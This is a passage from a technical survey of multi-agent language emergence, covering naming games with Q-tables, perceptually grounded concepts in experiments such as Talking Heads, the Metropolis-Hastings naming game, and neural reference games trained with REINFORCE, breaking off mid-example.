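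The idea of reading one table in two directions predates the 2022 article. Lenaerts and colleagues had described the naming game with learning automata, which are simple devices that shift the strengths of their possible actions after reward or punishment. Their agents also have one matrix of meanings and words. A speaker rescales the row for its meaning so that the entries add up to 1, and a listener does the same with the column for the word. After a success, the strength p of the chosen pairing rises by δ(1 − p), and each competitor's strength falls by δ times its own value. With δ = 0.1, a row of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09. Bidirectional Q-learning uses the same kind of update, except that its strengths move towards 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Lenaerts and colleagues found that this version behaved much like the original naming game. Agents did badly in early trials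 if they chose words with probabilities equal to these strengths, so the researchers had them always use the strongest. The 2022 article therefore mainly translates an existing mechanism into the terms and algorithms that most machine-learning researchers now use.

### What goes wrong with two tables

A programmer could easily give each agent one table for speaking and another for listening. Shearer notes that this is the common choice in models where agents do both. Suppose A and B each have two tables and have settled on these habits:

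| | ball | box |
|---|---|---|
| A says, and B understands | bado | kiru |
| B says, and A understands | kiru | bado |

Every game between them succeeds. A calls the ball "bado" and B calls it "kiru", and each points to the ball when it hears the other's word. But their coherence is zero, since they never use the same word for the same thing, and A would misunderstand its own words if it heard them from someone else. They have learned two one-way codes, and because every reward is already 1, neither agent has any reason to change.

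A third agent makes this arrangement unstable. If A and B both speak to C, and C has a single listening table, C can only understand both of them if they use the same words. The same is true when A or B listens to the other two. So when three or more of these agents all talk to one another, perfect success requires a single language. Each agent still has to learn every word-object pairing twice, because what it learns by listening doesn't help it speak. This argument assumes that listeners treat all speakers alike. Neural listeners can learn each speaker's habits separately, and *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that populations with fixed roles reached 95 per cent success this way without a shared language.

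With one table, an agent that learns to say "bado" for the ball has also become more likely to understand it that way. This does not make the agent fully consistent, as the following table shows:

| | bado | kiru |
|---|---|---|
| **ball** | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| **box** | 0.7 | 0.8 |

This agent says "bado" for the ball, because 0.5 is the highest value in the row. But if it hears "bado" it picks the box, because 0.7 is the highest value in the column. When another agent says "bado" and means the ball, the game fails, and with α = 0.5 the value for "bado" and the box drops to 0.7 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.7) = −0.15. From then on the agent picks the ball when it hears "bado", which matches how it uses the word. With separate tables for speaking and listening, the same failure would correct the agent's listening but would not affect its speaking.

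Shearer uses a different method for reading one table in both directions. The speaker draws on its record of how often it has used each word for each meaning. The listener combines the same kind of record with its expectation of which meanings are likely in the situation, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The agents get no feedback on whether a game succeeded. The speaker strengthens the pairing it used, and the listener strengthens the pairing it guessed. In simulations with two agents and three meanings, both still often ended up with the same signalling system, provided that they had similar expectations about which meanings would come up. If this holds more widely, some of the agreement attributed to reward in other models may come from the agents' shared situation and from each agent using one table for both roles.

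### Multiple-Q and multiple-R

*Efficient Convention Emergence through Decoupled Reinforcement Social Learning with Teacher-Student Mechanism* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2018) applied Q-learning to a shared lexicon four years before the 2022 article. Its agents had ten concepts and ten words, which allow 10¹⁰ different lexicons. Earlier reinforcement learning methods in this field treated each complete convention as one action, and those that Wang and colleagues review handled at most six conventions. Wang and colleagues instead made each concept a state and each word an action, so an agent needs only 100 values and can improve its word for "belt" without changing the rest of its lexicon. Bidirectional Q-learning breaks up the problem in the same way.

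Wang and colleagues' game differs from the naming game because it has no listener. Both agents see the same concept, each picks a word for it, and they succeed if the words match. For "belt", they could both pick "ribbon" or both pick "stripe". But every game would also succeed if the whole population said "ribbon" for all ten concepts, and the reward does nothing to discourage this pooling. Wang and colleagues prevent it with a separate rule that stops an agent from choosing a word it has already used for another concept. The naming game doesn't need this rule, since a listener who heard "ribbon" for everything would be right only one time in ten. Leung and colleagues call games of pure coordination like Wang's an oversimplified version of the naming game.

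Wang and colleagues were worried about another problem. Q-learning tends to overestimate values when rewards are noisy, and theirs were random numbers around a positive or negative average. Suppose three words are all really worth 0 and the agent's estimates are −0.2, 0 and 0.3. An agent that looks at the highest estimate will think it can get 0.3. Their two methods reduce this error by pooling information from neighbours:

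- In multiple-Q, the agent finds its own best word for the next concept that will come up. It then looks up the values that its neighbours give to that word, averages them together with its own, and uses the result as its estimate of future reward. Agents with more connections count for more in the average.
- In multiple-R, the agent keeps a running average of its rewards for each pairing of a concept with a word, averages it with its neighbours' figures for the same pairing, and moves its Q-value towards the result.

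Wang and colleagues tested populations of 1,000 agents with about 20 neighbours each. On random networks, 90 per cent of the agents shared a lexicon after 20,542 time steps with multiple-Q and 14,224 with multiple-R. The best competing method, in which agents copy parts of their neighbours' lexicons, took 48,712 steps. On networks where a few agents have very many contacts, the two new methods were almost equal, at 18,624 and 18,688 steps, and the copying method never reached 90 per cent. When agents could also ask neighbours which word to use, both new methods were about 15 per cent faster.

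Wang and colleagues attribute multiple-R's lead to the fact that it corrects the rewards themselves, where the overestimation starts. A simpler reason may be that multiple-Q adds an estimate of the reward from the next concept, which comes up by chance, whatever word the agent has just said. On average this extra term is the same for every word, so it adds noise without helping the agent choose between them. The naming game avoids this because each game is a complete episode.

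Both methods depend on an agent reading numbers from its neighbours' memories, which is possible in a simulation but not between speakers of a language. They also require all agents to store their values in the same format, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' aim of finding a method for open systems of dissimilar agents without a central authority.

### Conditions for a human-like language

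Van Eecke and Beuls wanted to rule out shortcuts of this kind. They thought that reinforcement learning was already similar in many ways to the conditions under which human languages emerge, and that none of the remaining differences were fundamental. They expected the six properties in their position paper to be harder to achieve.

The first is autonomy. Agents should make their own decisions and deal with the world and each other only through their own sensors and actuators. This rules out central control, mind-reading and broadcasting. Van Eecke and Beuls argue that a language can only emerge among agents with different hardware and software if it doesn't depend on anything inside them being the same. A common design in machine learning, in which all agents use copies of one neural network, breaks this condition, and so does multiple-Q. The ban on broadcasting is harder to justify on these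 grounds, if the ban covers speaking to several listeners at once. In *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* (2016), robots play a naming game by sending each word to every robot nearby, and robots of different makes could do that too. People also talk in groups and overhear each other. The stricter rule does keep the experiments simple, because it is always clear who learned what from whom.

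Interactions should also be local and learning decentralised, so that only the two agents in a game can learn from its outcome. Van Eecke and Beuls require this for robustness, since systems that organise themselves without a centre are known to recover from large disturbances. The designs that break this condition most clearly use differentiable messaging. *SimSiam Naming Game* (2024) lists DIAL, CommNet and TarMAC as examples. In DIAL, the training procedure works out how a slightly different message would have improved the listener's result, and passes the correction back through the message into the speaker's network. A human speaker sees only that the listener has brought the wrong thing. An agent that has its own sensors and makes its own choices can therefore still fail this condition because of what it receives during training.

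Van Eecke and Beuls want every agent to both speak and listen, and to integrate the two abilities, so that it can say what it has learned as a listener and understand what it says. The single Q-table does this. The urn models of Lewis's game do not, because one player always sends signals and the other always receives them. Many experiments with neural agents divide the roles the same way. Fixed roles are a reasonable way to study whether a code can arise, but they leave out cases like a child who learns a word by hearing it and then uses it with somebody else.

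A researcher should also be able to understand the emergent language, at least well enough to check what the messages do. A Q-table makes this easy. Leung and colleagues read off each agent's complete lexicon, count the different lexicons in the population, and find the most common one. Messages between neural networks are often strings of numbers or symbols with no obvious meaning, and the listener may achieve a high success rate without using them.

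Adaptability means that the agents can adjust their language when tasks or surroundings change, without having to start a new one. It depends heavily on how the learning rule weights past rewards. For example, a word might succeed 1,000 times in a row and then fail twice. With a constant learning rate of 0.5, its value falls from about 1 to 0 and then to −0.5, so the agent soon tries another word. If the agent instead averages all its past rewards, the value is still about 0.996 after both failures. Multiple-R relies on such averages, and the urn rule similarly becomes slower to change as rewards accumulate. This slowness would not matter in an experiment that ends once everyone agrees. Freezing a network's weights after training removes the ability to adapt altogether. Adapting quickly also has a drawback, since an agent that gives up a word after two failures will do so even when the failures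 are accidental.

### Adding a word to the table

The last property is an inventory that the agents can expand, adding words, concepts and grammatical structures as they need them. This is normal in the language-game tradition but awkward in reinforcement learning. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) explains that the standard algorithms solve Markov decision processes, which model decision problems with a fixed set of actions. In a naming game, however, the speaker can choose from a set of possible new words that *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* calls "virtually infinite".

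A word is an action for the speaker and an observation for the listener. When a speaker invents "fusemo", it gains a new action, and each agent it talks to encounters a new state. A listener has no learned values for that state, so it can only guess what the word means. In the classic naming game, the speaker then points to the object and the listener adopts the word. An agent that learns only from reward would have to try the concepts one by one.

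When an agent adds a new word to its Q-table, the difficulty is choosing the word's initial value. In *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions*, each agent's vocabulary is a matrix of meanings and words that starts out full of zeros. A 1 marks a pairing that the agent uses, and a 0 means that the agent does not have the word. In a Q-table with rewards of 1 and −1, however, zero is the value of a word that succeeds half the time, which is higher than the value of any word that has recently done badly. Suppose an agent's only word for the ball has just failed and its value has fallen to −0.3. If a new word is available at 0, a speaker that always chooses the highest value will drop a word that some of the population knows for one that nobody has heard. If this happens after every failure, the population will keep inventing words. If new words start at −1 instead,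 the agent will hardly ever say them.

In the naming game, a speaker invents a word only when it has none for the topic. The game's designer sets this simple rule, so the agent does not learn it from reward. A reinforcement learner could in principle treat inventing a word as an action with its own value. It would then have to learn when inventing increases reward, and the answer would change as the population came to agree, because inventing is necessary in the first games and harmful in nearly all later ones.

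Two more technical assumptions fail. The proofs that Q-learning finds the correct values require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which it cannot do if new actions keep arriving. And a neural network that chooses among words usually has one output for each word, so a larger vocabulary means a larger network. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* avoids the second problem with a policy whose size does not depend on the number of actions. It uses similarities between actions, so an agent can guess what a new action will do from what related ones have done. This helps a robot that acquires a slightly different grip, but it helps much less in a naming game, where words are arbitrary and an agent cannot tell from the sound of "fusemo" what the word will be useful for.

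Most researchers therefore fix the list of words in advance. Leung and colleagues give their agents 100 words for 100 concepts, and Wang and colleagues give theirs ten for ten. Lenaerts and colleagues also supply all the words, and admit that this is unrealistic and done only for simplicity. A fixed list sets the size of the table, and when it has exactly as many words as there are concepts, it also rules out the large surplus of synonyms that a population normally produces and then has to eliminate. Agents that need a different word for each concept must then use every word once.

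The rows of the table raise the same problem as the columns, because in all these models the agents share a ready-made list of concepts. Q(c, w) has a row for the ball before any agent has seen one. Van Eecke and Beuls wanted the list of concepts to be expandable as well, and both later worked on this with Botoko Ekila, their co-author on the 2022 article, and others. In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024), the agents begin with an empty inventory and observe a world of continuous measurements, so they have to form the concepts as well as the words.

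## How words become tied to what agents perceive

A robot with a camera starts with numbers rather than a ready-made list of concepts, and two robots looking at the same thing get slightly different numbers. In an example from Nevens and colleagues, two small humanoid robots look at a group of toy monsters. One records the average colour of the green monster as 7, 246 and 9, and the other records 5, 243 and 2, because they see it from different angles and in changing light. If the speaker sent its numbers, they would match nothing the listener sees. A word therefore has to stand for a category, here a region of colours around a typical one. Each robot has to form that category for itself because it cannot access the other's memory.

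Nevens and colleagues describe each game as one pass through the semiotic cycle ("semiotic" means having to do with signs):

1. Both agents perceive the scene and turn it into a list of objects with measured features.
2. The speaker conceptualises the topic, which means finding a category that fits the topic and none of the other objects.
3. The speaker says the word it associates most strongly with that category.
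4. The listener looks up the category that it associates most strongly with the word.
5. The listener interprets the category by applying it to its own list of objects, and points to the best match.
6. The speaker gives feedback and both agents align, as in the naming game, except that they now adjust their categories as well as their words.

The agents share only the scene and the sound of the word. A game can fail because the listener doesn't know the word or because the two agents attach it to different categories, and the agents have to correct both problems using the same feedback.

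### The discrimination game

An agent can practise the second step alone. In a discrimination game, it looks at several objects, one of which is the topic, and assigns each to the category that fits it best. It succeeds if no other object falls into the topic's category.

Suppose an agent measures horizontal position on a scale from 0 to 1 and has two categories, the left half and the right half. It sees objects at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It can single out the first as "left", but "right" fits both of the others. If the topic is the object at 0.6, the agent fails. It can then split the right half at 0.75, which gives the topic its own category. Repeated splitting produces a tree of increasingly fine distinctions for each feature.

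A single agent can tell objects apart by any feature that differs between them. If a red triangle is on the left and a blue square is on the right, it can use colour, shape or position. A listener who hears an unknown word and sees the speaker point to the triangle cannot tell whether the word means "red", "triangular" or "left".

### Talking Heads

Steels's Talking Heads experiment presented this problem to the public using cameras and coloured shapes. Each site had two movable cameras. Agents travelled between sites over the internet, and two agents could play only when both were using cameras at the same site. The agents measured colour, brightness, position, size and shape, and grew a tree of categories for each.

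In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report that the first run, in the summer of 1999, comprised 400,000 games. The population grew to just under 2,000 agents, who produced about 8,000 words and 500 concepts. The core vocabulary had about 100 words, the most important of which stood for simple colours and positions, such as red, green, left and up. Words for finer distinctions rarely spread because they seldom led to success. For example, a category based on a subtle difference in brightness might work from one camera and fail from the other.

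The agents also resolved some of the ambiguity in pointing. For a long time the word "bozopite" had two meanings in the population, large in area and large in width. Wide shapes usually have a large area, so agents who disagreed about the word still pointed to the same object. The disagreement showed only in scenes where the two meanings picked out different objects, such as those with a very tall, narrow shape. After enough of these scenes, lateral inhibition left the word with one meaning. The agents also narrowed the possibilities in advance by preferring the feature on which the topic stood out most. Between equally good categories, they preferred the one for which they already had a stronger word, so their vocabulary influenced which distinctions they made.

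The experiment depended heavily on pointing. Sometimes a camera moved out of position and agents pointed to the wrong objects, and these errors destroyed the language they had built. In a simulation with 20 agents and ten meanings, no language formed while the pointing was very unreliable. A language formed when Steels and colleagues made the pointing accurate, and it survived when they made the pointing unreliable again, because the established words had become a better guide to meaning than the gesture.

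Some of the 8,000 words came from visitors to the project's website, who could launch agents and teach them words. Steels wanted this because he was curious how humans would interact with the system. In a second series of installations, in 2000 and 2001, new agents at first arrived too quickly for a shared language to form, but one emerged later.

### Colour with and without language

The Talking Heads agents learned categories and words together, so the experiment could not show how much the words helped make the agents' categories alike. Steels and Belpaeme separated the two kinds of learning in a simulation with ten agents. The agents saw four colours at a time, drawn from 1,269 standard colour chips and encoded using a model of human colour vision. Each agent represented a colour category with a small network that responded most strongly to certain colours and more weakly to less similar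 ones.

In one version, the agents only played discrimination games. Each agent strengthened the categories that worked, added new ones when it failed, and let all of them fade slowly. After 1,000 games, the agents could single out the topic almost every time, but they had divided the colours into different categories. In the other version, they also had to name the topic to a partner, and a category grew stronger when communication using its word succeeded. Communicative success reached about 90 per cent, but not 100, because some colours lie on the border between two categories, and people also disagree about such colours.

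Steels and Belpaeme measured how far apart two agents' sets of categories were, with 0 for identical sets. They ran five populations for each method, including one in which agents inherited their categories and those who discriminated best left mutated copies of themselves:

| How agents acquired categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
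| Learning with language | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Genetic evolution without language | 0.1 to 0.4 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

Agents that learned alone formed categories hardly more similar to those of their own population than to those of other populations. When agents also used language, their categories were about ten times closer to their own population's than to other populations'. Steels and Belpaeme conclude that language can help form the categories it names, and that if agents had first learned categories alone and then tried to name them, their categories would have differed too much.

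Figures from different rows of the table are not strictly comparable because, as Steels and Belpaeme point out, the measure falls when agents have more categories. Comparisons within a row are safer. Populations that never met also had more similar categories with language than without it, which contact cannot explain. Genetic evolution produced shared categories without any language too, but over many generations instead of within a lifetime.

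Steels and Belpaeme tested whether the uneven distribution of colours in the real world could make agents' categories alike without any conversation. They used a standard clustering method to extract categories from pixels in photographs of natural and urban scenes. These categories still varied between agents, though about half as much as categories from evenly spread colours. The categories from photographs were only slightly closer to human colour categories, with a correlation of 0.62 for natural scenes and 0.58 for urban ones, against 0.56 for random colours.

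Several commentators thought the model simplified too much. *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005) objects that agents in the guessing game pick up colour words quickly, while children take a long time over them. It recommends a model in which learners compare the uses of a word across many situations. Jameson's *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* objects that the model leaves out much of the variation in human colour perception, since all the agents see colours identically. In another commentary, David Bimler points out that some people with red-green colour deficiency know that red and green are opposites, although they judge red and green samples to be very similar. They must have learned this from other speakers, but the guessing game has no way to pass on such knowledge, because its words only pick out objects.

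### A concept as a set of weighted measurements

Botoko Ekila and colleagues addressed both the missing list of concepts and the differences in perception. Their method works for any objects described by continuous measurements, and each agent can have its own set of sensors. A word in an agent's memory consists of a form, a concept and a score between 0 and 1. For each sensor, the concept has a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a weight ω for how much the sensor matters. The distribution has a typical value μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far values usually stray from μ.

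The similarity between a concept c and an object with sensor values x₁, x₂ and so on is

sim(c, x) = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σₖ ωₖ) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ).

A sensor value equal to μ contributes its full weight. A value one standard deviation from μ contributes 37 per cent of its weight, and a value two standard deviations away contributes 14 per cent. Because the weights are divided by their sum, a concept that uses many sensors has no advantage over one that uses few.

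One word that emerged in the experiments was "demoxu". In one agent's memory, it gave weight to only three of 20 sensors:

| Sensor | μ | σ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the object | 0.035 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Area of the box around it | 0.041 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Area relative to the image | 0.009 | 0.001 | 1 |

Suppose the topic has the values 0.036, 0.041 and 0.009. The first is half a standard deviation from the value for "demoxu" and the other two match exactly, so the topic's similarity to the word is (0.61 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.87. The closest other object has the values 0.039, 0.047 and 0.010, which gives (0.14 + 0.14 + 0.37) / 3 ≈ 0.21. The difference, 0.66, is the discriminative power of "demoxu" in this scene. For each word that fits the topic better than any other object, the speaker multiplies the word's discriminative power by its score, then says the word with the highest product. With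 a score of 1, "demoxu" would be chosen over a word with a discriminative power of 0.9 and a score of 0.5.

"Demoxu" roughly means "small, and filling most of its box". The agent used it for small spheres in 73 per cent of cases, but "small sphere" would be a mistranslation because the concept has no weight on colour or the number of corners.

If no word singles out the topic, the speaker invents one. The word's concept starts with the topic's sensor values as its μs, 0.01 for every σ and 0.5 for every weight, and the word itself starts with a score of 0.5. A listener who doesn't know the word says so, sees which object the speaker meant, and adopts the word with the same starting values, except that the μs come from the listener's own sensors.

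Alignment changes both the scores and the concepts. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the word's score and lower the scores of the other words that would have singled out the topic. Ordinary lateral inhibition would lower all these scores equally, but here two words can fit the same object without being synonyms, as "small" and "red" do. The agents therefore lower each competitor's score by 0.02 times the similarity between its concept and that of the word used, calculated by comparing the concepts' bell curves and weights for each sensor. A word with the same concept as "demoxu" loses the full 0.02. By the same formula, a word that depends on colour alone loses less than 0.007, however well it fits the object.

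Both agents also update the concept they used. They include the topic's values in their running averages and standard deviations, and they work out which set of sensors best separates the topic from the other objects. They then raise the weights of the sensors in that set and lower the others much more steeply. A new sensor starts with a weight of 0.5, which rises to 0.62 after one useful game but drops to 0.08 after one useless game. After that drop, it takes five useful games to get back to 0.5. A concept that starts with 20 equally important sensors can therefore end with three. If the listener points to the wrong object, both agents take 0.1 off the word's score, and the listener adjusts its concept towards the right object.

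Pointing is much easier here than it was for the Talking Heads. Botoko Ekila and colleagues implement it by giving the agent the topic's feature vector, the list of sensor values that the agent itself perceives for that object. The agent never sees the other agent's values or the true ones, but always knows which object its partner meant. No camera can slip out of position, so the problem that wrecked the Talking Heads' language cannot arise.

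### What happens when sensors differ

In the main experiment, ten agents played a million games about CLEVR scenes, which are computer-generated images of simple coloured solids. The 20 measurements for each object came from image-processing software. Each scene had three to ten objects, so a random guess would succeed at most one time in three. Success reached about 90 per cent within 50,000 games. The average vocabulary swelled to about 90 words and then shrank, as in the naming game. Botoko Ekila and colleagues ran the same method on chemical measurements of wine and on records of card payments, and then made perception harder in several ways on CLEVR. These are the averages of ten runs on scenes that the agents had not seen before:

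| Condition | Success (%) | Coherence (%) | Words in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, all sensors | 99.65 | 93.86 | 46.7 |
| Wine | 99.74 | 88.67 | 52.7 |
| Card payments | 99.67 | 87.72 | 51.4 |
| Same 10 of 20 sensors for all agents | 99.60 | 92.82 | 47.3 |
| Random 19 of 20 sensors for each agent | 98.47 | 89.73 | 48.3 |
| Random 10 of 20 sensors for each agent | 85.55 | 59.00 | 52.7 |
| Each agent loses 1 sensor halfway | 98.31 | 90.15 | 47.1 |
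| Each agent loses 10 sensors halfway | 89.95 | 66.61 | 47.7 |
| Large fixed calibration errors | 99.61 | 93.73 | 46.2 |
| Small noise, new in every game | 98.40 | 82.65 | 47.7 |
| Large noise, new in every game | 87.04 | 46.58 | 49.0 |

Having few sensors did almost no harm when all agents had the same ones, but having different sensors caused problems. Two agents that each have a random ten of 20 sensors share only five on average, and a word that depends on sensors the listener lacks has no definite meaning for it. The agents still succeeded in more than 85 per cent of games, though they agreed on which word to use in only 59 per cent. Each tended to use words that suited its own sensors but often understood words it would not have chosen.

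Calibration errors were harmless because the agents don't need to have the same numbers, as long as each agent's numbers are consistent over time. If one agent's area sensor always reads 0.1 too high, its μ for "demoxu" is also 0.1 too high, and it still picks the same objects. Noise that changes with every game removes this consistency.

Agents that lost ten sensors halfway through had a success rate of 89.95 per cent, compared with 85.55 per cent for agents that never had those sensors. Botoko Ekila and colleagues take this as a sign that a language formed while the sensors work remains useful after they fail. However, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and agents that lost one sensor did no better than agents that had always lacked one.

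They also tested for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. After a million games about CLEVR, the agents played a million about wine and then returned to CLEVR, where their success was 99.60 per cent, compared with 99.61 before. The agents store each word separately, so learning one need not overwrite another. But wine was probably an easy test. Success fell to zero when it was introduced, which suggests that the old words did not apply to wine and so were left unchanged. A second world with the same sensors but different useful distinctions would be a harder test.

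Botoko Ekila and colleagues also tested whether the agents' concepts depended on which colours appeared with which shapes. They trained the agents on cubes in four colours and cylinders in four others, then swapped the colours for the test. Success was 99.62 per cent, against 99.63 without the swap, so the concepts did not depend on the pairing. The researchers call this compositional generalisation, but every message was still a single word, so the result does not show that the agents could build messages from parts.

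### Accepting a name without reward

All these agents learn the outcome of each game. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, object that children learn most words without anyone pointing to the right answer. Infants do have joint attention, the ability to look at the same thing as somebody else and know it. In the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, joint attention replaces feedback. Both agents look at the same object from different viewpoints, and the speaker says a name, which it draws at random according to how probable each name is given what it perceives. The listener already has a name of its own for the object, and has to decide whether to replace it. It accepts the speaker's name with probability

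r = min(1, P(z | speaker's name) / P(z | listener's name)),

where z is the listener's internal representation of the object, and P(z | name) is how strongly the listener would expect such a perception if the name were right. Suppose the listener calls the object "kiru" and hears "bado". If its perception is four times as likely under "kiru" as under "bado", it switches with probability 1/4. If the perception fits "bado" better, it always switches. It then updates its categories to match the names it has settled on, and the agents swap roles.

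The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a change and accepts it with a probability that corrects for how the proposal was made. Here the ideal distribution is the one that a single mind with access to both agents' perceptions would assign to the names:

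P(name | both perceptions) ∝ P(name | speaker's perception) × P(listener's perception | name).

The speaker proposes names in proportion to the first factor, so that factor cancels out of the acceptance probability and only the listener's factor remains. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, the agents sample names and categories as if they had pooled their observations, although neither sees the other's internal state.

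They tested this with two agents and ten possible names. One agent saw images of handwritten digits, and the other saw the same images rotated by 45 degrees. A second test used photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables, rotated by 25 degrees for one agent. The table shows how well the agents' categories matched the true ones, averaged over the two agents, and how much they agreed on names. For both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

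| Rule | Digits: categories | Digits: agreement | Fruit: categories | Fruit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| No communication | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Accept every name | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Pooled perceptions | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

Talking improved the agents' categories as well as their agreement, and brought them about level with a system that had access to both agents' internal states. Agents that accepted every name did not make these gains, because they copied each other's mistakes. Steels and colleagues also found that plain copying is not enough, and concluded that agents need to test their words for success and cannot reach a shared vocabulary from statistics alone. The new game has no such test, but the listener still rejects names that fit badly with what it perceives.

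Without reward, the words also play a smaller role. The listener knows which object the speaker means before hearing the name, so the name does not help it find the object as it would in the guessing game. The result shows that agents can agree on names and improve their categories, but not whether they could then use the names to complete a task. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extends the game from two agents to many, and *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) applies the acceptance rule to emotion in embodied agents.

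### Agents with different vision systems

Agents can differ in how they process images, as well as in the angle from which they see them. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave two agents different vision systems, which were pretrained neural networks that stayed fixed during the experiment. The agents looked at photographs of everyday scenes and exchanged five-symbol captions drawn from a vocabulary of 100 initially meaningless symbols. The listener compared the speaker's caption with one of its own, using an approximate version of the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The agents were not rewarded for successful communication, as they are in most studies that train neural agents to communicate about images.

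Ochiai and colleagues tried three pairs of vision systems. To measure how alike two systems were, they checked whether both treated the same pairs of images as similar. They then tested whether one agent's caption could pick out the right image from ten in the other agent's representation, where chance is 10 per cent:

| Pair of vision systems | Similarity of the systems | Agreement between captions | Right image found (%) |
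|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5 |
| Larger and smaller version of one design | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0 |
| Two different designs | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5 |

Agents communicated less well as their systems became less alike, but they still did better than agents that never communicated. The middle pair shared 39 per cent fewer captions than the identical pair, though each caption covered a similarly narrow range of images. The pair with two different designs shared far fewer captions, and each covered a wider range of images.

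The shared captions also favoured one agent. In tests of matching an image to the right caption, the second agent's captions worked for the first agent in 70.3 per cent of cases, but the first agent's worked for the second in only 47.7 per cent. That lower figure is poor, because when Ochiai and colleagues had the listener in the middle pair accept captions at random, the resulting captions were nearly meaningless but still scored 47.8 per cent on the same kind of test. So two agents can seem to share a language that mostly reflects how one of them sees.

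The middle pair also served to test the acceptance rule. A listener that accepted every caption agreed closely with the speaker, but the two ended up with only three or four different captions for all the images, compared with about 91 under the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this pooling. All these figures come from only three runs per condition. Because the vision systems were fixed, the words could not change how the agents saw, whereas words did change the colour categories of Steels and Belpaeme's agents.

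## Neural agents that learn to communicate from reward

Most machine-learning researchers give their agents neural networks instead of Q-tables, because a table can't have a row for every possible photograph. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable weights, which training shifts in whatever direction improves the result.

### The reference game from picture to reward

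Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used a reference game that runs as follows:

1. The program draws two of 463 kinds of object, such as a cat and a car, takes a photograph of each, and makes one of them the topic.
2. An encoder turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Here it was an image-recognition network that had already learned to classify pictures.
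3. The speaker's network receives both lists, with the topic always first, and computes a score for each symbol in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one symbol at random according to them.
4. The listener's network receives the symbol and the same two pictures in random order. It converts all three into lists of the same length and computes how well the symbol matches each picture. Another softmax turns the two results into probabilities, and the program draws the listener's choice.
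5. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and both adjust their weights.

The two networks share no weights, and a symbol starts out as just an entry in a list. In other versions, the speaker sees only the topic, the listener chooses among many more candidates, or the message is a string of symbols that the speaker produces one at a time.

A reconstruction game gives the listener no candidates to choose from, so it has to reproduce the topic from the message alone. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) used objects with six attributes that each take ten values, for a million possible objects. The listener gives a probability to every value of every attribute, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true object.

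Agents can solve a reference game with far fewer messages than a reconstruction game. If the speaker can see both candidates, two symbols are enough for any number of objects, because "the paler one" and "the darker one" distinguish the objects in nearly every pair. Without candidates, a speaker needs a million different messages to identify any of a million objects. Pooling therefore need not lower the reward in a reference game, but it always does in a reconstruction game. The feedback differs too. Rita and colleagues' listener is told the right answer, as a listener in the classic naming game is when the speaker points, and only the speaker has to learn by trial and error.

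### How a symbol blocks the gradient

Programmers usually train a neural network by computing the gradient of its loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. They start from the loss and work backwards through the network, one operation at a time. This works for the listener but fails for the speaker at the point where the program draws a symbol. A tiny change in the speaker's weights changes the probability of each symbol smoothly, but the symbol drawn either stays the same or jumps to a different one. Its rate of change is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the speaker's weights.

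One way round this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It never differentiates the symbol. Let π(m | x) be the probability that the speaker sends message m for topic x, and R(m) the average reward that follows. The speaker's expected reward is

J = Σₘ π(m | x) R(m),

and its gradient is

∇J = Σₘ ∇π(m | x) R(m).

This sum covers every possible message, and the speaker sends only one. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇log π:

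∇J = Σₘ π(m | x) R(m) ∇log π(m | x).

Each term now carries the probability of its message, so the sum is an average over the messages that the speaker actually sends. The speaker can send one message, receive the reward r, and change its weights by

α (r − b) ∇log π(m | x),

where α is the learning rate. The baseline b is usually the average of recent rewards. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0, but it makes individual updates less erratic.

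### One step with a ball and a box

Suppose the only objects are a ball and a box, the only symbols are "bado" and "kiru", and each agent's network is just a score for each pairing. All scores start at 0, so both agents choose at random. The topic is the ball, the speaker sends "bado", and the listener happens to point to the ball. With α = 1 and b = 0.5, the gradient of the logarithm is 1 − 0.5 for the symbol sent and −0.5 for the other one, so the speaker's scores for the ball become

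- bado: 0 + (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
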